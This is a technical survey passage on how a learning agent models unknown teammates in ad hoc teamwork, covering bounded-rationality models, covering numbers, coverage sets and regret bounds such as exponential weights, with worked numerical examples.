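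People visited 399 of the 870 states. Their steps were almost always optimal in about 60% of those states, optimal 50% to 90% of the time in about 30%, and almost never optimal in about 10%. However, most states in the last group had only one visit, by a person who happened to make a mistake there. The formula that converts these shares into precisions is also questionable. In a state where half of the possible moves are optimal, someone moving at random would choose an optimal move 50% of the time, but the formula would give that person a precision above zero. Hanina and colleagues also pooled everyone's records, so their estimates describe an average person and not a particular partner. They had not yet used the estimates to control a robot.

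### Limits on search

Another approach is to model what causes the errors. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that the Boltzmann model makes an action's probability depend on its true value but not on how hard that value is to work out. They describe an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When finding a path to the orange star takes more search, the agent goes to the blue star, even though the path to the orange one is the same length or shorter. Adding noise to optimal choices cannot explain this change.

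Their model assumes that the agent runs a known search procedure but stops early. Let $b$ be the number of steps after which it stops, $p(b)$ the probability of that budget and $\pi_b$ the policy that results. Then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_b p(b)\,\pi_b(a\mid s).$$

The learner estimates $p(b)$, and the agent's goal if it is unknown, from the agent's behaviour. This is computationally feasible for any procedure that can be stopped at any point and still give an answer, because one run up to the largest budget also produces the answers for all smaller budgets.

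Unlike random noise, a limited search produces errors that persist. A chess player who looks two moves ahead will miss the same three-move trap every time. Jacob and colleagues tried the model on simulated agents in mazes, on people describing colours to one another, and on human chess games:

| Task | Search budget | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes: next step | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill: intended colour | 84.0% | 83.9% |
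| Colours, games grouped by difficulty: intended colour | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating: next move | 44.17% | 43.77% |

The figures are the share of correct predictions. The alternative was a Boltzmann model in the mazes and the colour game. In chess, it was a stronger model that also searches ahead but varies how much players rely on the search instead of their first instinct.

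The large advantage in the mazes is weak evidence, because Jacob and colleagues generated those agents from their own model. With real people, the differences were less than one percentage point and did not always favour the search budget. More encouragingly, the estimated budgets in chess rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game, as one would expect if they measure how far people think ahead. But the designer still has to choose the search procedure, and if the partner relies on some other shortcut, the model does not include the true policy at any budget.

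Jin, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, let a learner estimate its partner's search depth during play, treating each depth as a type. In one of their games, two players take turns moving a single figure. Each step onto a burning tile deducts 2 points, and beyond the fire lie coins worth 100 each. The expert looks 20 steps ahead, while the novice looks only two and cannot see that the coins are worth reaching.

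Two experts cross the fire and earn 1,490 points in 20 turns. When an expert mistakes a novice partner for another expert, it keeps stepping into the fire and the novice keeps stepping back out, so the pair finishes with −20 points. An expert that estimates its partner's depth makes this mistake only once, loses 2 points and then stays on the safe side of the fire. Knowing the partner's limits prevents the repeated losses, but the pair still doesn't reach the coins.

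In a more complex test, teams of one expert and one novice played checkers. In each game, one team's expert estimated its partner's depth and the other team's expert did not. Over 960 games, the teams whose expert made the estimate won only slightly more often than they lost, by a margin of 3.3% of all games.

Jin and colleagues assume that the learner knows every possible search depth and that a partner differs from it only in depth. The learner can simulate only partners that search no deeper than it does, so it treats a stronger partner as its equal. To allow for noise, they reduce a depth's weight gradually, according to how much value the partner's move would have lost at that depth, so one odd move does not rule that depth out. But every partner in their experiments was a depth-limited search program, and a person who looks four moves ahead may judge the resulting positions quite differently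 from a program that searches to the same depth.

### Limits on memory

People also forget, and Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues model this in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* with a person who remembers only the last $k$ steps of working with a robot. The person works out the robot's plan from these steps, then switches to it with probability $\alpha$, called their adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own.

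The robot does not know $\alpha$ but can learn a lot about it from a few disagreements. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the robot's plan is obvious, the chance that the person still holds out after four steps is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, it is $0.8^4$, or 41%. The robot can therefore press for a better plan at first and give way if the person seems stubborn.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 51 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm in clearing bottles from a table. The robot had information about which bottle was better to pick up first. Teams performed significantly better when the robot estimated its user's adaptability than when it always followed the user's choice, and users still trusted it. The model gives zero probability to a person abandoning both plans for a third one. Because the model also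 allows for clumsy joystick movements, the robot could still make a prediction, but it would treat a deliberate change of plan as clumsiness.

Melo and Sardinha (2015), in *Ad hoc teamwork by learning teammates’ task*, study a partner who remembers the learner's last $N$ actions and chooses a best response to them. If $a_n$ is the learner's latest action and $U$ the team's payoff, the partner picks an action $b$ that maximises

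$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}U(a_{n-t},b).$$

The learner receives no payoffs during play and does not know which task the team is doing. It has a list of possible tasks and gives more weight to those that predict the partner's actions well. Over $n$ rounds with $m$ possible tasks, its expected number of wrong predictions exceeds that of the best task on the list by at most $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln m}$. For two tasks and 100 rounds, this bound is about 5.9.

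A learner may predict its partner well and still not know which task it faces. In Melo and Sardinha's example, two agents buy parts for a computer and a monitor, and each agent is better at assembling one of the two. The learner has replaced one of the agents but does not know which. Whatever one agent buys, the other's best reply is the same in either case, so the partner's purchases do not reveal which agent the learner replaced. The pair quickly learns to buy matching parts from one supplier, but may settle on the wrong division of labour and earn \$4 per package instead of \$6.

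Melo and Sardinha note that the bound takes the history of play as given, so it ignores how the partner would have responded if the learner had acted differently. The model also cannot represent a partner who ignores the learner. If the learner always played B in the A/B game, a partner who followed the model would soon play B every time, so the cycling partner does not fit the model.

### What a partner is able to do

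A partner may also avoid an action because it cannot perform it. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a partner by a list of abilities, such as chopping vegetables or carrying plates, which should stay the same from one task to the next. The learner guesses a list, plans how the pair would do the task if the guess were right, and keeps the guess if the plan resembles what happened.

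This worked well with simulated partners that planned in the same way as the learner. Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 225 episodes of a version of Overcooked, with some abilities switched off. People rarely followed the single plan that the learner had computed, so the learner rejected nearly every guess about their abilities, including good ones. Comparing their play with up to 50 different plans for each guess reduced the share of abilities the learner got wrong from 49% to 29%, from 75% to 39% and from 46% to 27% for the three sets of restrictions.

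In two of the three sets, the improved method did little better than a learner would have done by assuming that people could do everything. Three of the ten abilities were switched off in these sets, so that assumption would have been wrong about 30% of them, compared with 29% and 27% for the improved method. Even a correct list of abilities would leave much of the partner's behaviour uncertain because, as Tisnikar and colleagues stress, it determines which plans are possible but not which one the partner will choose.

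## Third view: let a finite set stand in for infinitely many policies

A formula for the partner's errors helps only if the partner errs in roughly that way. A more cautious designer can avoid assuming how the partner errs and spread models evenly over all the policies a partner might have. Hardly any partner will match one of these models exactly, but if the models are close enough together, every partner will be near one of them. The learner can then treat its partner as that nearby model, and the designer can work out how much reward the learner loses by doing so.

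### What a near miss costs

A finite set of policies is an $\varepsilon$-cover of a larger class if every policy in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of some member of the set. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest such set. For partners in the A/B game who ignore past play, a policy is the probability $p$ of playing A, so five types with $p$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover all of these partners with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

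A learner that acts on a model within $\varepsilon$ of the truth loses at most $3\varepsilon$ a round, or 0.3 with the five types. Playing A earns $p$ on average and playing B earns $2(1-p)$, so the learner misjudges A's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ and B's by at most $2\varepsilon$. It picks the worse action only if these errors reverse the order of the two payoffs, which requires the payoffs to differ by no more than $3\varepsilon$.

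Against the real partner, who plays A 60% of the time, the learner now chooses the right action. After the typical run of 12 A's and 8 B's, it gives the 0.5 type a weight of 50% and the 0.7 type 48%, so it predicts A with a probability of 59% and plays B. In the long run, the weight concentrates on the 0.5 type, because its KL divergence from the partner is 0.0201, compared with 0.0226 for the 0.7 type.

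These divergences are almost equal because the partner is exactly halfway between the two types, so the learner takes a very long time to decide. After 1,000 rounds, the learner still has a nearly 40% chance of playing A, since a slight excess of A's is enough to favour the 0.7 type. On average it plays A in a total of roughly 14,000 rounds. These mistakes eventually stop, whereas the learner with two types loses 0.2 a round forever.

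If the partner instead played A 61% of the time, Bayesian updating would converge on the 0.7 type, and the learner would play A and lose 0.17 a round permanently. With five types, the learner makes this kind of permanent mistake only if the partner plays A between about 60.3% and 66.7% of the time, and it loses at most 0.19 a round. With the original two types, the range starts at 50%, and the loss can be as high as 0.5 a round.

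### The price of a finer cover

The argument carries over to larger tasks. Let $\hat\pi$ be the model nearest to the true partner policy $\pi^*$, and suppose that replacing one with the other changes the value of any learner policy by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\mu^*$ is the best response to $\pi^*$, then

$$V(\mathrm{BR}(\hat\pi),\pi^*)\ \ge\ V(\mathrm{BR}(\hat\pi),\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ V(\mu^*,\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ V(\mu^*,\pi^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

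The first and last steps use the closeness of the two policies. The middle step holds because no policy does better against $\hat\pi$ than the best response to $\hat\pi$. So one of the $N$ best responses is within $2\varepsilon$ of ideal. A learner that sees only its own rewards must find it by trying the responses out. Over $T$ rounds, a good algorithm earns less than the best of the $N$ responses would, by a total on the order of $\sqrt{NT}$.

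Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, add up the two losses. Ignoring constant factors, the learner can achieve

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \lesssim\ \inf_{\varepsilon>0}\Bigl\{\varepsilon T+\sqrt{N(\varepsilon)\,T}\Bigr\}.$$

In this setting, a robot moves first and a human expert replies. The human knows the reward function and always gives the best reply, so the robot could predict the human perfectly if it knew the reward function too. The cover is therefore over possible reward functions.

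A finer cover shrinks the first term and increases the second. If it takes $d$ numbers to describe the unknown function, $N$ is roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^d$. The best compromise is then $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(d+2)}$, and regret grows like $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, which is sublinear but close to linear when $d$ is large. With $d=10$, it takes on the order of $10^{12}$ rounds to bring the average loss down to 0.1.

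Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, run into the same growth. They study an agent that tries to steer how another agent learns, which means planning over the policies themselves, and they make the space of policies finite by laying a grid over it. To cover a ball of radius $R$ in $D$ dimensions with cubes of side $\lambda$ takes

$$\left(\frac{2R}{\lambda}+1\right)^{D}$$

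points, and the centre of each cube is $\lambda\sqrt{D}/2$ from the nearest corner. The cubes must therefore get smaller as the dimension rises. Keeping every policy within 0.1 of a grid point in a ball of radius 1 takes about 230 points in two dimensions and more than $10^{15}$ in ten.

Sometimes no method can avoid this problem. Zhao and colleagues describe a self-driving car that changes lanes aggressively among drivers who always brake in time. Because the car never observes a collision, aggressive moves appear as good as safe ones. In the mathematical version, the robot picks a direction and the human makes up for any bad choice, so the reward is the same for every direction except those close to the right one. The robot has to search for that direction, and in the worst case its regret grows at least as fast as $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$, even if it observes the human's replies perfectly. Zhao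 and colleagues call this the "curse of expertise". In another of their examples, the human's reply points directly to the goal, and a robot that observes the replies has regret of order $\log^2 T$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for one that observes only rewards.

### When the price is only logarithmic

Each action by the partner is evidence about every model at once, whereas a reward is evidence only about the response the learner tried. Suppose that after $n$ observations, each bad model has at most an $e^{-cn}$ chance of having predicted the partner better than the best model. With $N$ bad models, the chance that at least one of them is ahead is at most $Ne^{-cn}$. This becomes small once $n$ exceeds $(\ln N)/c$, so squaring the number of models only doubles the data needed.

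Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a bound of this kind for an agent that learns to copy an expert from recordings. The same mathematics applies to a learner that models a partner from recordings of the partner's play. The method picks the policy $\hat\pi$ that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Its error is the squared Hellinger distance between the episodes that the two policies would produce,

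$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\Bigl(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Bigr)^2,$$

which lies between 0 and 2. If the true policy is one of $N$ candidates and there are $n$ recorded episodes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the squared distance is at most

$$\frac{6\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}.$$

To see the effect of the logarithm, suppose each episode of the A/B game now contains ten unrelated situations, and the partner has a separate probability of playing A in each. With five possible values for each probability, the grid has $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ policies, but the natural logarithm is only 16.1. For a partner on the grid, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 1,200 episodes if $\delta$ is 0.05. A learner that had to try a separate response for each policy would need far more, about a billion episodes, to bring $\sqrt{NT}/T$ down to 0.1. This comparison is rough because the two bounds measure different kinds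 of error.

For an infinite class, Foster and colleagues replace $N$ with a covering number and add a term for the distance to the nearest member. Small errors at each step accumulate over an episode of $H$ steps, so the cover has to be $H$ times finer. The extra fineness usually matters little, because for many classes $\ln N$ grows only with the logarithm of the fineness.

The number of situations matters much more. In the repeated cooperate-or-defect game, describing a player who remembers one, two or three rounds takes 4, 16 or 64 probabilities. With five possible values for each probability, $\ln N$ is 6.4, 25.8 or 103, so the data needed quadruples with each extra round of memory. If the partner may respond to the whole history, new situations appear faster than observations, and the bound never becomes useful.

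The recordings also have to cover the situations the learner may reach. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn to play a game from records of equilibrium play, using features that describe each situation and action. The number of recorded episodes their method needs grows in proportion to the number of features and with the square of a coefficient that measures how far a best response to a learned policy can lead away from the recorded situations. The coefficient can be infinite if each situation has its own features. It falls to 1, its minimum, if every situation has the same features, but the model then can't tell situations apart. An ad hoc learner faces this problem whenever its response to a new partner takes the pair into situations that the partner's earlier teams never reached.

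### Small errors near zero

So far "within $\varepsilon$" has meant a small difference in probability or payoff, which is a poor measure for a learner that relies on likelihoods. Suppose a partner in the A/B game plays B once in 100 rounds, and the nearest model never plays B. The probabilities differ by only 0.01, and acting on the model would lose no payoff, because A is the best response to both. But the first time the partner plays B, the model's likelihood drops to zero and stays there. If the model gave B a probability of one in a million, its weight would stay above zero, but that first B would reduce it by a factor of 10,000 relative to the weight of the true policy.

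Foster and colleagues therefore measure closeness in log-probabilities. In their definition, a set is an $\varepsilon$-cover if for every policy $\pi$ in the class there is a member $\pi'$ such that

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi'(a\mid s)}\le\varepsilon$$

for every action $a$ in every situation $s$. The condition works in one direction only. A model may overestimate how likely a rare action is, but it must not underestimate any action by much. The five types in the A/B game meet this condition with $\varepsilon\approx 0.22$, because for every possible partner there is a type that underestimates neither action by more than a factor of 1.25. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses policy covers, with bounds that give the set of policies still plausible after the data are in.

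Statisticians often use brackets for the same purpose. A bracket consists of a lower and an upper function, and contains every policy whose probabilities lie between them. The bracketing number is the smallest number of narrow brackets that together contain the whole class. In the A/B game, the upper function for all partners who play A between 40% and 60% of the time gives 0.6 to each action. These values are never lower than such a partner's true probabilities, but they add up to 1.2, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing them by 1.2 gives the 0.5 type, which underestimates the probability of either action by a factor of at most 1.2.

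The logit response suits this approach because it never gives an action zero probability. Foster and colleagues show that if two partners' payoff estimates, each multiplied by that partner's precision, differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, then their log-probabilities differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. A designer who covers the payoffs therefore also covers the policies. If payoffs are weighted sums of $d$ known features, $\ln N$ is roughly proportional to $d$.

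### Partners outside the covered class

A cover removes the need for the true policy to be on a finite list, but the true policy must still belong to the class that the list covers. Foster and colleagues' bound has an extra term for when it doesn't. If $\pi$ is the closest available policy, a single choice adds

$$2\ln\Bigl(1+\sum_a\frac{(\pi^*(a)-\pi(a))^2}{\pi(a)}\Bigr).$$

For one round of the A/B game with the 60% partner, this is 1.39 with the original two types and 0.08 with the five. The distance itself cannot exceed 2.

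A finer grid still leaves out the partner who repeats A, A, A, B, B, because it covers only partners who ignore past play. To include that partner, the designer would have to cover policies that remember the last three rounds.

### Partners who behave alike

A designer can shrink a large set without losing anything if some of its models always predict the same behaviour. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) calls such models behaviourally equivalent and credits the idea to Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006). The idea comes from research on interactive POMDPs, in which an agent that cannot see everything plans using its beliefs about the world and about the other agents' beliefs.

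The running example is a game with two doors. One hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold, and each of two agents can open a door or listen for growls. The partner can assign any probability from 0 to 1 to the tiger being on the left, so there are infinitely many models of the partner. But the partner has only a few sensible plans for a game of a few steps, and each is best over a range of beliefs. The learner can keep one model from each range, give it the combined weight of all the models in that range, and discard the rest. Zeng and Doshi prove that this doesn't change the learner's best plan.

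The saving grows as the game goes on. At each step the partner can make six possible observations: a growl from the left or right, combined with a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence. Each observation leads to a different belief, so one model can become 7,776 after five steps. Most of these predict the same behaviour as some other model, and Zeng and Doshi's method avoids generating the duplicates.

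Finding which models are equivalent normally requires solving all of them. To avoid this, Zeng and Doshi solve a few at random, then solve another only if its beliefs are more than $\varepsilon$ from those of every solved model. This again uses an epsilon-cover, now over the partner's beliefs. The method ran about ten times faster than an earlier clustering method and lost a similar amount of reward. But two very close beliefs can lead to different plans if they fall on either side of a threshold, and Zeng and Doshi acknowledge that the effect on the learner's own plan is hard to determine precisely.

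A coarser grouping puts together all models that predict the same next action. The number of groups then never exceeds the number of actions available to the partner, however long the game. But the learner loses track of which models belong together over time, so in the tiger game it may expect a sequence of door openings that none of the original models would produce.

### Partners who call for the same response

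Two partners can behave differently and still have the same best response. In the game with ten situations, the best response to any partner is a choice of A or B in each situation, so the 9,765,625 policies on the grid have only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ different best responses. By the earlier calculation, a learner that had to find the right response by trial and error would need about 100,000 episodes instead of a billion.

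Li and Han's types are groups of this kind, but every policy in a type must also let the pair earn the same amount. This makes the groups smaller. The policies at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all have B as the best response, but it earns 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0 respectively, so Li and Han would count three types. If each of the ten situations comes up once per episode, the grid contains 26,604 of their types, far fewer than the number of policies but far more than the number of responses.

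The algorithm behind their result is Maximize to Explore, developed by Zhihan Liu and colleagues. Before each episode it picks the model $\theta$ with the highest value of

$$V^*(\theta)+\eta\,\ln L(\theta),$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the probability that the model gives to the partner's play so far and $\eta$ sets how much the evidence counts. The learner then plays the best response to that model. The first term leads it to test partners with whom it could earn a lot, and the second drops them if they don't fit. Adding near-copies of a model hardly changes which response comes out on top. If a learner instead drew a model at random according to Bayesian weights, starting from equal priors, it would favour a response simply because the designer had listed many partners who call for it. In Li and Han's experiments, Maximize to Explore did better than three standard kinds of learning algorithm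 when the list was long but contained few types.

The number of models a learner needs can also depend on how its partners reason. *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) considers a learner that knows the payoffs and tries to lead its partner to the best joint action. The partner may respond only to the learner's last action, or it may be trying to lead too. If it is trying to lead, the learner has to consider what the partner believes about the learner, and so on, which seems to give exponentially many models. Agmon and colleagues prove that the number worth considering grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

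In one example, the pair starts at a joint action worth 8, and the best one is worth 10. If the learner jumps straight to its part of the best plan, a partner who only responds to past actions will lag behind, and the pair gets 1 in that round. The learner does better by going through intermediate steps worth 6 and 8. If the partner is leading and takes the learner for a simple responder, one intermediate step worth 8 is enough. When both reason more deeply, they go straight to 10, and further levels of reasoning change nothing because no intermediate steps are left to remove.

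Choosing the wrong model from this short list can still permanently lower the team's payoff. Agmon and colleagues give an example with four agents, two of whom only respond to what the others last did. If the learner wrongly assumes the remaining teammate is also a simple responder, the learner and that teammate fail to coordinate, and their moves send the other two into a cycle worth 1 and 6 in alternate rounds. The team never leaves this cycle and averages 3.5 per round when it could have had 20. Zhao and colleagues' bound does not apply to a task like this, because it assumes the learner faces the same choice afresh in every round.

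### Minimum coverage sets

Another approach is to start from the responses the learner needs. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, call it a minimum coverage set if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. For partners in the A/B game who ignore past play, the minimum coverage set is "always A" and "always B". These two policies include an exact best response to each of the infinitely many such partners.

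In a task with finitely many states and actions, the set of all deterministic policies is a finite coverage set, Rahman and colleagues note, but it is usually far too large to search. Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, looks for part of a minimum coverage set by training $K$ learner policies $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ together with $K$ partners $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. It maximises the total reward of the matched pairs, subject to two conditions for all $i\ne j$:

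$$V(\mu_i,\pi_i)\ge V(\mu_j,\pi_i)+\tau,\qquad V(\mu_i,\pi_i)\ge V(\mu_i,\pi_j)+\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is a small positive margin. The first condition makes each learner policy a better response to its own partner than any other learner policy is, and the second prevents duplicate partners. During training, the algorithm adjusts a separate penalty for each condition. The resulting partners are then used to train a single agent that can adapt.

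The earlier methods BRDiv and LIPO instead reduced the reward from mismatched pairs as far as possible, with a fixed weight on that goal. This can make them miss useful responses. In one task, two players on a grid earn 10 if they both go to corner A or both go to corner B, and 8 if they both go to C or both go to D. If one goes to A or B and the other to C or D, they still earn 6. A method that penalises every reward from a mismatch also penalises those 6 points, so it tends to miss C and D. L-BRDiv only requires matched pairs to earn more than mismatched ones, and C and D meet that requirement because 8 is more than 6.

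L-BRDiv was the only method to find all four responses in this task, though every method found them when mismatched corners gave no reward. In a repeated game with three actions, L-BRDiv found all three best responses, while the other methods found two. In the hardest task, partners had to collect three objects together, which they could do in six orders. L-BRDiv found five of these orders in three runs and four in the remaining run, again more than the other methods. These tasks are small enough for Rahman and colleagues to know the full set of responses. In a larger task, the designer would have to choose $K$ without knowing how many responses exist.

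### Having the right response and choosing it

A coverage set ensures that a good response is available, but the learner may still choose a worse one. In the A/B game, the minimum coverage set for the original two-type list already includes both policies, yet the learner settles on the wrong one against the 60% partner.

Maximize to Explore would not solve this learner's problem. It would favour the 0.1 type at first, because the expected payoff is 1.8 points a round with that type and only 0.9 with the 0.9 type. But the evidence for the 0.9 type keeps growing and eventually outweighs the difference in payoff. Li and Han's guarantee does not rule this out, because it assumes that the true policy is in the hypothesis set.

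A designer who uses likelihoods to choose between responses therefore shouldn't cut the list down to one model per response. In the game with ten situations, doing so would reduce the logarithm from 16.1 to 6.9, which saves little data, and could bring back the two-type list's error in every situation. The five types do better because they include extra partners who call for the same response, which makes the best predictor more likely to lead to the right action.

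A learner that chooses responses by what they earn can keep the short list. If it tries both A and B often enough against the 60% partner, it will find that B earns more, whatever its types predict. The $\sqrt{NT}$ term is small because there are only two responses to compare, and there is no $\varepsilon T$ term because one of them is an exact best response.

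## Fourth view: seek guarantees that do not need the true policy

Every method so far requires the partner's policy to belong to some class of policies, or at least to be close to one that does. A designer who doubts that any such class is adequate can instead compare the learner's reward with what it would have received by following each of a few other policies. The designer wrote these policies, so the learner can always switch to any of them. This makes it possible to prove guarantees that hold whatever the partner does.

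### External regret and exponential weights

Let $\Phi$ be the benchmark class, a set of policies for the learner, and let $\pi_k$ be the partner's policy in episode $k$, which may change from one episode to the next. External regret is

$$\mathrm{ExtReg}(K)=\max_{\mu\in\Phi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[V(\mu,\pi_k)-V(\mu_k,\pi_k)\bigr].$$

If the partner keeps to one policy and $\Phi$ contains a best response to it, this equals the regret defined earlier. The formula does not account for how the partner would have reacted to a different learner, so *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls it inadequate for adaptive opponents.

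In the A/B game, let the benchmark class be "always A" and "always B". The learner sees the partner's action after each round, so it knows what either would have earned. The obvious method, follow-the-leader, plays whichever action would have earned more so far. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, point out that this works very well when rounds are independent draws but performs badly on some other sequences. Suppose the partner repeats B, A, A. Both fixed actions earn 2 points per cycle. Follow-the-leader starts each cycle with a tie and guesses, which earns 1 point on average. It then plays B twice while the partner plays A, earning nothing, so over 1,000 rounds it earns about 333 points less than either fixed action.

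Exponential weights avoids this by never committing fully. Let $G_{t-1}(a)$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned in the first $t-1$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner plays $a$ with probability

$$p_t(a)=\frac{e^{\eta G_{t-1}(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta G_{t-1}(b)}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the learner favours the action that is ahead. With $n$ actions, payoffs between 0 and $m$, and $T$ rounds, the expected regret against the best fixed action is at most

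$$\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,m^2T}{8}.$$

A higher rate reduces the first term, which comes from starting with equal probabilities, but increases the second, which comes from reacting to chance. The best rate makes the two terms equal, which gives the bound $m\sqrt{T\ln n/2}$ in *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026).

For 1,000 rounds of the A/B game, the best learning rate is about 0.037. After 12 A's and 8 B's, "always A" would have earned 12 points and "always B" 16, so the learner plays B only 54% of the time. After 600 A's and 400 B's, it plays B 99.9% of the time. Each term of the bound is 18.6, so the expected regret is at most about 37 points against any sequence of moves. Against the partner who plays A 60% of the time, the learner's expected regret is about 22 points, compared with about 197 for the two-type Bayesian learner.

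De Rooij and colleagues note that Bayes' rule is a special case of exponential weights, with a learning rate of 1 and each option scored by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the data. In the A/B game, exponential weights avoids the Bayesian learner's mistake by scoring actions on their payoffs instead.

As with agnostic regret, the value of the guarantee depends on how well the best option in the benchmark class performs. Against the partner who repeats A, A, A, B, B, the best fixed action earns only 0.8 of a possible 1.4 points a round. But the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, so the designer can use a much larger class. Including all 256 deterministic policies that respond to the partner's last three moves raises the bound from 37 to 105 points and guarantees the learner an expected total of about 1,290 out of a possible 1,400.

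### The price when the partner is on the list

If the partner plays A 90% of the time, exactly as one of the Bayesian learner's types predicts, the Bayesian learner loses about 1 point in total, however long the game lasts. Exponential weights, with its rate set for 1,000 rounds, loses about 19 points because it changes its probabilities slowly. A longer game needs a lower rate, which raises the loss to about 187 points over 100,000 rounds.

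Starting the rate high and lowering it in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ removes most of this loss. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) proves that this version's total expected loss stays below a fixed limit if rounds are independent draws from one distribution and one option is better than the rest by some margin. In the A/B game with the 90% partner, this version loses about 4 points. It also keeps a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt{T\ln n}$.

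Relying on these guarantees still sacrifices a lot of reward when the types describe how a partner reacts. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that plays at random against a partner that copies its previous move breaks even on average. Its external regret against the three fixed moves is small, because the copier's moves are then random too. A Bayesian learner with the copier among its types would win almost every round.

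### Games with states

In a longer task, the learner can treat each policy in the benchmark class as one option and run exponential weights over whole policies. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows when this succeeds in Markov games, where both players' actions determine the rewards and the next state. The paper is written for competing players, but its results extend to players with shared goals.

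Their algorithm picks a policy at random according to the current weights and plays one episode. The partner then reveals the policy it has just used. From this, and from its estimates of how actions change the state, the learner calculates roughly what every benchmark policy would have earned, and updates the weights. The calculation is deliberately optimistic about actions that the pair has seldom tried. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $J$ joint actions, external regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

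$$H\sqrt{K\ln|\Phi|}+H^2S\sqrt{JK},$$

leaving out some logarithmic factors. The partner's class of policies does not appear, so the partner can follow any policy at all, including one that depends on everything so far in the episode. The benchmark class appears only through its logarithm. With ten states, ten steps and two actions for the learner, there are up to $2^{100}$ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and step, but the logarithm is only 69.

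But a real partner, and certainly a human one, cannot hand over its policy after each episode. Liu and colleagues prove that if the learner sees only the partner's actions, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes for about $2^H$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps in each. With 30 steps, that is about a billion episodes. This can happen even in a small game of fixed size with a partner who never changes policy, because a partner who remembers the whole episode can make the game behave as if it had a hidden state. A partner who picks at random each episode from only $H$ simple policies is nearly as difficult for the learner.

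Even when the partner reveals its policies, the learner's regret can be large if the benchmark class includes every policy that uses the history. In one example, the players score only by matching on the last move of the episode, and the partner follows a randomly chosen sequence of moves each time. Any learner matches half the time. But until the number of episodes approaches $2^H$, some policy that chooses its last move based on the partner's earlier moves would, in hindsight, have matched almost every time. No learner could have done better without knowing the sequences in advance, so the large regret partly reflects an unreasonable benchmark.

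Computation also limits these guarantees. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in all such games, even if the learner knows the game and the partner draws its policies from a small known set and reveals each one.

Other researchers have therefore lowered the benchmark. One lower benchmark is the Nash value of a competitive game, which is what the learner can secure against the worst possible opponent. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher one, which limits that imagined opponent to policies the real one used. If the real opponent never changes policy, this gives ordinary external regret. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) then gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt K$ on this benchmark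 against any opponent, even when the learner cannot see the opponent's actions. But the algorithm may have to track $(HK+1)^S$ tables of predicted losses, or about $10^{40}$ for $S=10$ states, $H=10$ steps and $K=1{,}000$ episodes.

The benchmark can also be low. If the A/B partner plays A 60% of the time in half the rounds and 90% in the other half, the benchmark is only 2/3 of a point per round, though always playing A would earn 0.75.

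### Training against the worst mix of partners

The methods above adjust the learner's policy from one episode to the next. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* instead prepares a policy before the learner meets anyone. It starts from a finite set of training partners but does not assume how common each one is. Let $U(\mu,\beta)$ be the average payoff of policy $\mu$ when $\beta$ gives the probability of each partner. The method looks for the policy that achieves

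$$\max_\mu\min_\beta U(\mu,\beta).$$

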